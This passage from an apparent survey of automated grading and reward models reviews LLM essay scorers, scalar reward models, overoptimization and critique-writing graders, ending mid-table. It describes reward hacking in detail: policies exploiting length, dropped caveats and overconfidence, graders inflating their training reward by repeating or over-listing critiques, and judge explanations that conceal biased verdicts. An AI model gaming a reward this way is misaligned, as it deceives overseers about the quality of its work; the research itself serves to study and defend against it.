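A language model can score an essay on ten criteria almost as easily as on one, which removes much of the extra work of analytic scoring. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compares five openly available models on three large sets of essays. One prompt gave only the scale and the names of any criteria, and the other added the full rubric. The table shows agreement with human scores (QWK) for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B.

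| Essays | Human scores | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, by US students | One overall grade | .53 | .60 |
| ELLIPSE, by English learners | Six criteria | .32 | .24 |
| DREsS, mostly by English learners | Three criteria | .41 | .39 |

The model agreed with people more closely on the overall grades. However, the essays, scales and human graders differed between the sets, so the study can't show that overall grades are easier for a model to give. Uto's estimates suggest that the human scores for ELLIPSE are unusually noisy, which would lower agreement for any grader.

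The full rubric improved overall grades but usually worsened grades for separate criteria. The paper suggests that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with each other. Another explanation is that the rubric may have changed how strict the model was more than how well it told the criteria apart. With the full rubric, the model's average error shrank from −0.39 to −0.05 points on ASAP 2.0 but grew on the other two datasets, and QWK falls when a grader becomes too severe.

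The model was much stricter about some criteria than others. On ELLIPSE, with the short prompt, it scored grammar 1.04 points below the human graders on a five-point scale but cohesion only 0.12 points below. An overall grade would have hidden this difference, so scoring each criterion separately is useful for auditing a grader even when the individual scores are unreliable. Five essays were typically enough to detect that the model was too harsh on grammar.

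Asking a model to score separate criteria evidently doesn't guarantee that it will rely less on length than people do. On ELLIPSE, length correlated .33 with the model's scores and .18 with the human scores. On ASAP 2.0, the model's correlation was the lower one, at .47 compared with .71 for the human grades. The paper interprets this as closer attention to the rubric, but scores with more random error would also correlate less with length.

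Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues varied the prompt more systematically. For *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash grade 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Each model used 27 prompts, which combined three choices:

- no rubric, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric
- no information about the usual spread of grades, some information, or information plus a warning that models bunch their scores in the middle
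- an immediate overall grade, an assessment of three criteria before the overall grade, or a discussion of which grade band fits before the exact mark

The amount of rubric detail explained 57% of the prompt-to-prompt variation in Gemini's error but had no significant effect on the other two models. The method of reaching the grade explained 35% of the variation for GPT and 32% for Claude but had no significant effect on Gemini. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for GPT, for example, of 8% to 60%.

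These percentages show how much a choice mattered, but not which option was best. The best combination of model and prompt at each of the three universities is better evidence of that, and none of these winners assessed the criteria separately. Two gave an overall grade immediately, and one discussed the grade band first. At one university, the winning prompt had no rubric. Corsi and colleagues picked the winners on the same essays they used to measure the error, so some of these prompts may have won by luck. Still, the results give little evidence that breaking a grade into criteria reliably makes it more accurate.

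The choice of prompt greatly affected how accurate the grades were. On a 100-point scale, the typical error at one university was 5.8 points for the best combination and 10.9 for the worst. Giving every essay the average grade would have produced an error of 7.0. A school that copied a prompt from another institution could therefore end up with less accurate grades than if it had given every essay the average grade.

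### Criteria inside the model

A model's scores alone can't show whether it keeps the criteria separate internally. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, in 25 language models. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The largest had about 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The study used 75 responses from BESTEP, an English test for college students in Taiwan. The test's rubric has six criteria, but no task uses all of them.

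To find out how a model represents a criterion such as grammar, they took 26 high-scoring responses and had another language model damage one quality at a time. Two trained graders correctly identified the damaged criterion in all 104 altered responses. The researchers then subtracted the average activations $\mathbf{h}$ for the damaged responses from those for the originals:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{grammar}} = \text{mean}\left[\mathbf{h}(\text{original})\right] - \text{mean}\left[\mathbf{h}(\text{grammar damaged})\right]$$

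The method produces a direction in the model's internal space that points from bad grammar towards good grammar. The criteria had partly separate directions in the two longer writing tasks, but not in the short-answer task, where responses averaged 47 words. Each direction in the short-answer task came from only five pairs of responses, so the method may have been too weak to separate the criteria.

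The researchers also used steering to test whether a model uses the criteria separately, since having separate directions doesn't show that it does. While a model graded a response with damaged grammar, they added the grammar direction to its activations and recorded the change in the score. They then repeated this with the direction for a different criterion, such as vocabulary. The matching direction raised scores more, but by only 0.007 points, or about 2% of the effect. Among the seven models that agreed best with human graders, the advantage was also about 2%.

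Matching and mismatched directions still had similar effects, 0.19 and 0.18 points, after Huang and colleagues removed the overlap between each pair. So the similarity doesn't seem to be fully explained by overlap, which makes pushing towards good vocabulary also push somewhat towards good grammar. For the most reliably measured directions, the advantage of matching was about 8%, so noise may have hidden some of it.

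The researchers conclude that the criteria work like several handles on one shared control. This resembles the halo effect, which the models could have picked up from human judgments in their training data. However, the researchers measured how steering changed the overall score, and a grader that judged grammar and vocabulary separately and then added the two scores would also give a response with bad grammar more points for better vocabulary. The experiment therefore shows that the overall score can rise while the actual problem remains, but it is weaker evidence that the model confuses the criteria. A more direct test would be to ask the model for a grammar score and see whether steering along the vocabulary direction changes it.

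Two other results are relevant to gaming. The direction for spelling and punctuation raised the score most, while the direction for relevance of the argument had no detectable effect, although it was among the most distinct. These small models seem to represent whether an argument is relevant, but their scores seem to depend little on it. Larger models with more training may behave differently, and even the best of these 25 models agreed only moderately with human graders.

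### Separating the criteria by design

The Duolingo English Test doesn't rely on a language model to keep the criteria apart. Its writing scorer divides writing skill into four subconstructs, or parts of the construct: content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar. It measures each of them with its own features. Duolingo gives these examples:

| Subconstruct | Example of a feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity between vectors representing the question and the response |
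| Coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model trained on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | Share of words at an advanced level |
| Grammar | Average complexity of the sentences' grammatical structure |

According to Huang and colleagues, the test uses each language-model feature in only one subconstruct, so the coherence rating can affect the final score only through the coherence subconstruct. They quote a 2026 report on the test's scoring, in which Nitin Madnani and colleagues warn that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability".

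This limits the damage from a trick. Suppose, with invented weights, that each subconstruct counts for a quarter of the final score and the language model's rating counts for half of the coherence score. A student who tricked the model into raising its rating from 3 to 6, half of the rating's range, would raise the final score by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 6% of its range. If one language model graded the whole response, the same trick could raise the score much further.

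But the design limits only where a feature can have an effect, not what the feature responds to. If a halo effect led the experts to rate responses with good grammar as more coherent, the language model could learn to do the same. Students can also raise some features directly, for example by using advanced words in complicated sentences, as BABEL did. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) explains that responses receive very low scores if they are off topic, repetitive or nearly meaningless. As with e-rater's flags, a milder version of BABEL's trick might go undetected.

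Duolingo reports that its writing scores correlate .85 with human ratings, while human ratings correlate .87 with each other. Duolingo infers from this that its scorer gives the same weight to the same aspects of writing as people do. The correlations don't support that inference, because a scorer can match human grades while measuring something else, as Page's did. They also aren't strictly comparable, since the .85 is based on ratings averaged over a test session and the .87 on ratings of single responses. The teachers' guide says the AI agrees with humans "about 85% of the time", which seems to confuse a correlation with a percentage of matching scores.

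A rubric states what a score is supposed to mean, which helps students prepare and gives critics something to examine, but it does not make a grader judge each criterion on its own evidence. Sunkavalli found that asking a language model about each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo. A testing company can check how well the criteria are separated by damaging one quality of an essay at a time and seeing which scores fall. If adding spelling errors lowers the score for ideas, correcting the spelling will probably raise it, so a student or a policy could get credit for better ideas without improving them.

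## Reward models that output a single number

Like a holistic essay scorer, the standard reward model gives each text one number for overall quality instead of scoring separate criteria. It learns from people's choices between texts rather than from grades.

### Learning from pairs of answers

To train a reward model, developers collect prompts with two answers each. An annotator, either a person or another language model, picks the better answer in each pair. Like a fine-tuned essay scorer, the reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and one answer, with a new final layer that outputs the reward $r$. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which uses only the output at the answer's last token (a word or piece of a word).

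Training relies on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have the same reward, the formula predicts that annotators will choose each half of the time. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the underlying assumption is that each answer has a hidden strength, which people's choices reflect with some noise. For each pair, the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce

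$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

which is largest when the model gives a much higher reward to the answer that the annotator rejected.

| Step | Essay scorer | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What people provide | A grade for each essay | A choice between two answers to the same prompt |
| What the model outputs | A predicted grade | A reward with an arbitrary zero point |
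| What training reduces | The squared difference from the human grade | The loss above |
| Effect of a strict grader | Lower predicted grades | None, if the choices stay the same |
| Who or what receives the score | The student | The algorithm that trains the policy |

Learning from pairs removes the problem of severity, because only differences in reward count, but it does not correct a preference that the annotators share. If annotators prefer longer answers, as human graders of timed essays may, the reward model learns to give them higher rewards.

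### How a slight preference becomes a large reward

Suppose annotators compare equally good answers, one of them 100 words longer than the other, and choose the longer one 60% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 60%, so the fitted difference in reward is

$$r(\text{longer}) - r(\text{shorter}) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41$$

If the reward is linear in length, 200 extra words add 0.81 to it, and the model predicts that 69% of annotators would choose the longer answer. With 1,000 extra words, the reward rises by 4.05 and the prediction is 98%. The annotators may never have seen a pair that differed this much in length, and many of them might have hated the longer answer.

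Length can also make up for an error. Suppose the same annotators choose a correct answer over an equally long incorrect one 80% of the time. Correctness then adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the reward, so an incorrect answer gets a higher reward than the correct one if it is 350 words longer.

A real reward model is a neural network whose reward need not be linear in length, but the 60% is realistic. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of preference data, in which always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels 56%, 60% and 63% of the time. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, so some of these matches may reflect quality rather than length.

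The reward models relied on length more than these figures suggest. On the 56% dataset, made up of answers to general questions, reward and length had an average correlation of .72 among answers to the same question. Training a policy against this reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the other two datasets, 27% and 53% remained.

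They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56% to 64% of the time, almost the same as for policies trained against the real reward models (58% to 63%). These simulated annotators may favor length themselves, so the result suggests a flaw in the reward models, the evaluation, or both.

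The reward models' scores correlated with length partly because most pairs were hard to learn from. The models' confidence stayed low on those pairs and rose mainly on pairs where the longer answer had won. Balancing the data so that longer answers won and lost equally often did not reliably solve the problem. On one dataset, it reduced the correlation only from .67 to .62.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for similar effects with other features. In a sample of the data used to train four reward models, when two answers differed in how much jargon they used, annotators chose the one with more 54% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, and compared people's choices with the reward models'. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority of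 people's on more than half of the pairs. For lists, they differed on only roughly 15%, because people liked the lists too. A reward model's preference for a surface feature is therefore not always wrong by its users' standards.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic demonstration of what happens when a policy optimizes such a reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much to use throughout training. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the outputs with the large one.

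The smaller models' rewards kept rising. The large model's scores rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. For best-of-$n$, the large model's score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

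Random error in the reward would not normally produce such a fall. If the reward were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for high reward would partly select for high noise, so quality would rise more slowly than the reward, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or something else is causing the fall. One possibility is that a feature that correlated with quality in the training data stops doing so when a policy pushes it to extremes, as rare vocabulary did in BABEL's essays.

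Larger reward models and more data led to higher peaks in quality. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on quality as stopping training early. The exact location of the peak is less informative, because another reward model stood in for human judgment. If that model shared some of the smaller models' weaknesses, real quality may have started falling before the measured peak.

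A current follow-up suggests that collecting more human choices helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a stand-in with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with up to 4 billion. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far the policy may move, measured by KL divergence. Once $K$ is well above $\log M$, further optimization brings no benefit and risks doing harm. Ignoring constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

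### Current reward models on altered answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one "hacked". Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of attack, and the test used 967 of these pairs. About half of the test pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, a language model rewrote a good answer to introduce one flaw, keeping the length and structure nearly the same, and law students reviewed the result. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the good answer, which would be 50% of the time if it chose at random.

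| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Worst attack | Feature exploited in the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% | Answering a related but different prompt |
| GRM Llama 3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% | Missing caveats |
| Skywork V2 Llama 3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% | Fake or unsupported authority |
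| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% | Polished style |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% | Fake or unsupported authority |
| FsfairX Llama 3 | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% | Missing caveats |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% | Broken reasoning |

Five of the eight models did worse than chance on at least one attack. The GRM model would reward a policy trained against it for dropping caveats, although the model's 74% average doesn't show this. Size helped only somewhat, since the largest model came third.

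Part of the problem could be that a language model wrote the flawed legal answers, and a reward model might score them higher for their style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found weak but consistent correlations between the rewards from five reward models and how closely an answer matched particular language models' writing.

Fein and colleagues also found the bias against caution outside legal answers. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the five models' accuracy at picking it over an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. The user's opinion also affected the scores. On questions the models otherwise got right, they scored the wrong answer higher 24% to 63% of the time if the user had suggested it.

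Their results for length show that a correction can overshoot. They paired an incorrect answer to a math problem with a correct one that was either concise (about 171 words on average) or verbose (about 477). The oldest model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, instead picked the correct answer less often when it was verbose.

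### Why removing one bias may not be enough

A policy can respond to a correction in its reward by exploiting a different flaw. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by training a small language model against one of the newer Skywork reward models and subtracting a simple length penalty of up to 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward.

The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

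The likely reason is that caveats add length. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a 15-token caveat lowers the reward by 1.2 points, and reward models also tend to give lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. Accuracy may also have fallen because the policy wrote less and so did less reasoning before it answered. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the damage, but not how much of the damage came from overconfidence.

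Static tests can miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can reliably distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test texts the same and varies only the starting policy. Different starting policies lead to different outputs after optimization, so the correction succeeds in one case and fails in another, even though every test score is identical. Knowing the true quality of every test text would not help, because the failure occurs in texts outside the test.

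They also rechecked a published length correction. Across all prompts and five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from .32 to .04. But policy training typically compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models favored shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one.

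Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on bias correction and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had worked. They recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward model, then measuring correctness along with side effects such as changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). This optimization test can still miss any side effect it doesn't measure.

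Older evidence of the same difficulty comes from methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a length correction did not relieve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Strengthening a length correction

The right amount of correction can be hard to find, even for length alone. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies to solve math problems using a grader that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a network a critic, though it outputs only a number, not a written critique. The grader learned from solutions that a program had checked, not from human choices, so annotators' tastes can't explain its biases.

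This grader gave lower scores to longer solutions even when the problem and the outcome were the same. The researchers subtracted an estimate of the length effect from the score and varied the strength of this correction across four training runs. They measured strength as the spread of the correction relative to the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. The starting policy solved 21.2% of the problems from a 2026 math competition.

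| Strength of correction | Change in length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy shortened its solutions without a correction, but lengthened them under the strongest correction until nearly all reached the limit. Accuracy rose at first in every run and then declined, and three of the four runs ended below their starting accuracy. Each setting had only one run, lasting between 87 and 257 steps, so the exact figures are less reliable than the change of direction.

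The 16% correction nearly stopped the drift in length, but it would have been hard to choose in advance. The strongest correction also led the average solution to state its answer 68 times by step 250, up from about twice at the start. Checking only length would have caught the growth but missed the repetition, which accounted for much of the decline in quality.

Li and colleagues got better results by turning the corrected score into a pass or a fail. All scores above the threshold earned the same reward, so the policy had much less to gain from small biases. In three runs of more than 300 steps, length stayed within 13% of its starting value and accuracy did not collapse. The coarse scale on a student's score report has a similar effect.

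The drawback was a lower peak, at 25.7% on average compared with 29.2% for the strongest continuous correction. The pass mark also became slightly too low as the policy changed. By step 300, the share of solutions that passed was about 5 percentage points above the share that were correct, compared with at most 1 point at the start. Li and colleagues could set the pass mark and measure this gap because a program can check the answer to a math problem. For an essay or a piece of advice, developers would have to set the pass mark using human or AI judgments, which may have the same biases as the reward model.

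## Graders that write a critique before their verdict

A reward model that outputs only a number gives no reasons that developers could inspect. The main alternative is a language model that writes an assessment first and then gives a score or picks the better of two answers. Researchers call this a generative reward model when they have trained it to grade. How well it resists gaming depends on what the model writes about the text and how much that assessment affects the score.

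### Two routes from a text to its score

A critique-writing grader reads a text $x$, samples a critique $z$, and then samples a score $s$ based on both. Averaged over all the critiques it might write, the probability of a given score is

$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, z)$$

The last term includes $x$ because the model still has the text as input when it generates the score. The formula doesn't require the score to depend on the critique. If $p(s \mid x, z)$ is the same for every $z$, the critique doesn't affect the score, and the grader is in effect a scalar grader.

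Padding can therefore raise the score in two ways: by leading to more favorable critiques, or by raising the score that follows a given critique. Let $m(x, z)$ be the average score for text $x$ after critique $z$. If padding turns $x$ into $x'$, the average score changes by

$$\sum_z \big[p(z \mid x') - p(z \mid x)\big]\, m(x', z) \;+\; \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\big[m(x', z) - m(x, z)\big]$$

The first sum is the effect through the critique, and the second is the effect that bypasses it.

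Suppose a grader writes a favorable critique of an essay half the time and then gives the essay a 4. The rest of the time it writes an unfavorable critique and gives a 3, so the average score is 3.5. The table shows three possible effects of adding filler to the essay.

| Effect of the filler | Favorable critiques | Score after a favorable or unfavorable critique | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
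| The critiques object to it, and the score depends only on the critique | 30% | 4 or 3 | 3.3 |
| The critiques object to it, but length also raises the score directly | 30% | 4.5 or 3.5 | 3.8 |
| The critiques praise it as thorough | 80% | 4 or 3 | 3.8 |

In the second row, the critiques get worse while the score goes up. In the third, the score follows from the critique as it should, but padding still raises the score. A critique protects against padding only if it identifies the padding and determines most of the score.

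### Arguments for and against resistance

The case for critiques is that a grader has to name a merit to justify a high score, and filler has none. If a student pastes in a second copy of an essay, a grader that has to describe the argument will still find only one.

Some evidence also suggests that graders have useful information that a bare verdict doesn't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 language models on pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better on the surface. The models' verdicts matched human labels only 46% of the time. A small classifier trained on their internal activations reached 85%, or 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Writing a critique might help a model use this information. But these models wrote no critiques, and a model can't necessarily use the information that a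 trained classifier can extract from it.

The argument against having graders write a critique first is that they can use it to praise padding as "detailed" or "comprehensive". Language models can write a fluent defense of almost any verdict, including one already determined by surface features. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) warns that in subjective evaluation, a grader's reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of causing it.

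This is easiest to demonstrate when the explanation comes after the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to pairs of texts, for example that one was from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. Swapping the dates on stories changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. Across six models and all label types, explanations mentioned the label 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for stories, so someone who read only the explanations would have missed most of the bias.

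Putting the critique first rules out the simplest form of this problem, but a model could still settle on a verdict early in the critique and spend the rest defending it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured something similar in models that were choosing actions. The researchers made the model choose immediately at many points in its reasoning, to see which action it preferred so far. In the median decision, the model reached its final preference 49% of the way through its reasoning.

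The second half of the reasoning therefore usually changed nothing, though the first half mattered, since the preferred action switched six times on average before it settled. If graders behave the same way, the opening of a critique may influence the verdict while the rest mostly justifies it. An early preference can still be a response to good evidence, and *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), which studies the same phenomenon, does not claim to prove that written reasoning is unfaithful.

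### Changing the critique to see whether the score moves

Researchers can test both arguments by checking whether the critique affects the score. They can keep the essay the same and delete the critique, swap it for a critique of a weaker essay, or change one judgment in it, such as from "gives no evidence" to "gives strong evidence". If the score stays the same, the critique did not affect it.

To test whether critiques keep a grader from rewarding padding, researchers can pad an essay and have the grader score it using the critique of the original version. If the score rises, the padding must have affected it directly, because the critique hasn't changed. Researchers can then have the grader write new critiques of the padded essay and check whether they are more favorable than the original's.

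A simpler check is whether the critique and the verdict agree. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a second language model to judge whether each critique supports its verdict. This catches contradictions, but a grader that chose the longer answer because of its length and then defended the choice well would pass.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the editing test on checklists. In one of their four tasks, twelve models graded students' chemistry answers. The models marked six to eight statements about each answer true or false, then gave a grade. Each statement had a fixed weight, so the marks determined the correct grade. The researchers then changed some of the marks and asked for the grade again. The table shows how often the grade matched the checklist for five of the models.

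| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 36% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 82% | 77% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83% | 83% | 70% |

The larger models usually gave the grade that the edited checklist implied, so the checklist did affect their grades. Some of the failures were probably arithmetic errors, because most of the problem disappeared when an external tool calculated the result from the checklist. The hybrid essay scorer described earlier gets the same benefit, because it uses a regression to turn a language model's judgments into a score.

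The models depended less on their checklists in a fact-checking task. Qwen 3 235B's verdict matched its checklist 45% of the time before the checklist was edited and only 12% of the time afterward. The twelve models were right 82% of the time on average without a checklist, so they could reach a verdict directly from the claim. A language model can also form an overall impression of an essay without a critique, so its score may not depend on the critique it writes.

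On most of the tasks, models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced a mistake than one that corrected it. A teacher who fixes an error in a model's checklist therefore can't count on the grade changing. Stronger instructions helped only a little, but training the models to follow edited checklists helped substantially.

Critiques in ordinary prose leave more room for the score to vary, because no formula converts a critique into a score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that failed to cite the decisive section of the law. Claude Opus 4.6 and two human examiners all noted the omission, but one examiner gave the answer 1.0, the other gave it 7.0, and Claude gave it 5.5.

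### Why rewarding correct verdicts reinforces bad critiques

Several research groups trained critique-writing graders in 2024. Zachary Ankner and colleagues' "critique-out-loud" reward models wrote a critique and then output a number. Dakota Mahan and colleagues' generative reward models wrote out their reasoning and then chose between two answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later shift from prompting and fine-tuning on examples to reinforcement learning.

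*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) takes the newer approach. Its grader reads a prompt and two answers, reasons about them, and then names the better one, with no ties allowed. The grader is instructed not to favor an answer because of its position or length.

In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the grader gets a reward when its verdict matches the human label, and the algorithm then reinforces every word the grader wrote, including the critique. When there are only two possible verdicts, many bad critiques lead to the right verdict by luck.

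Suppose half of a grader's critiques are sound and always lead to the right verdict, and the other half are unsound and lead to it half the time. The verdict is then right 75% of the time, and a third of the right verdicts come from unsound critiques. Those critiques earn the same reward as the sound ones. The problem is much smaller in mathematics, where a bad argument rarely ends in the right answer. If half of all arguments were bad and 1 in 1,000 of those reached the right answer, only about 0.1% of correct answers would come from bad arguments.

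Wang and colleagues estimated how often a correct verdict came with a flawed critique by comparing graders' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a grader. These figures may be too high, because a critique that makes a valid point the human didn't mention could count as flawed.

In one of their examples, the grader compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picked the right one but said that both were factually correct, and praised the winner for listing several connected factors. The human critic had objected to inaccuracies in the other answer. If training reinforces the grader's critique, the grader learns to reward a long list of causes, which a policy can produce whether or not the causes are correct.

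### Training on human critiques

Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by also rewarding critiques that resemble human ones. A language model extracts the main points from both critiques and matches them. *Precision* is the share of the grader's points that the human also made, and *recall* is the share of the human's points that the grader also made. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

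An assessment gets 0 if its verdict is wrong, 1 if the verdict is right, and a bonus on top of the 1 if F1 is also above 0.5.

When GPT-5 mini judged 49 critiques on its own, it agreed with the researchers' labels only 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 86% when it compared the critiques' main points with those of a human critic. Having a language model check another model's critiques therefore still leaves the problem of finding a reliable grader.

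Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. For the rest, the researchers trained another model to predict the reward. This predictor is a scalar grader. Its accuracy fell as the critiques changed during training, unless the researchers kept updating it.

Rewarding a 7-billion-parameter grader for its critiques as well as its verdicts raised its average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. It also changed the grader's vocabulary, which may be more relevant to gaming. The grader rewarded only for verdicts used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" more often, while the one trained on human critiques more often used "incorrect" and "unrelated". A policy can make an answer look comprehensive by adding to it, but additions are less likely to help with a grader that checks for errors.

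### How critics gamed their own training

A grader rewarded for its critiques can learn to raise its reward without writing better ones. Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall alone, and the grader learned to write too many criticisms. Its training reward went up while its benchmark results got worse. If a human critic makes three points, a grader that lists 30, including those three, has perfect recall even though 90% of its points don't match the human's.

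F1 penalizes this because most of the 30 points lower precision. But in longer training runs, the grader learned to exploit the reward in another way, by repeating identical critiques. Its assessments became extremely long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell.

The researchers don't explain exactly why repetition was rewarded, but it would be if the comparison counted every copy as a match. Suppose the human makes two points, and the grader makes one of them plus one that doesn't match. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5 and there is no bonus. If the grader writes the matching point nine times, precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64, so the grader gets the bonus without adding a new point.

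Experts fooled e-rater in much the same way in 2001 by repeating paragraphs. In response, ETS added a flag for repetition. Wang and colleagues similarly told the comparison model to check for repeated arguments first.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use a method that should make repetition useless. A model learns from human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a particular pair should cover. A second model checks the grader's critique against this list and labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. If there are $m$, $u$ and $e$ of these, the critique's score is

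$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

With three matches, one missing point and one incorrect point, $q$ is 6/9, or 0.67. Repeating a matched point doesn't change this, because each key point counts only once. But the formula doesn't penalize criticisms that aren't on the list, so a grader could still gain by writing a great many, since some might match. There is no sign that this happened, as the critiques stayed about as long as those from competing methods. However, each grader was trained for only one pass through its data, and longer training might have a different result.

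The method made the critiques more reliable. With a 12-billion-parameter model, 17.1% of correct verdicts had an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% when the researchers removed the reward for critique quality. The method also averaged 70.3% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for a grader rewarded only for correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues' method scored 67.2%, so its earlier advantage over that kind of grader did not reappear.

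A grader may write better critiques without basing its verdicts on them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a reward model receives only the generated text, so it can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification written to fit a conclusion. A grader could earn the full reward by writing an excellent critique and choosing the verdict some other way, as long as the verdict was usually right. Higher accuracy isn't strong evidence of resistance either, since the graders Liu and colleagues compared were similarly accurate on ordinary outputs but had very different effects in training.

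### Padding tests on graders that reason

The most direct evidence on padding comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested small Qwen 3 models as graders with their reasoning turned on and off. The researchers took pairs of responses with a known right answer and had a stronger model make the worse response wordier. They then measured how consistent the verdicts of a grader with 4 billion parameters stayed.

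| Type of comparison | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
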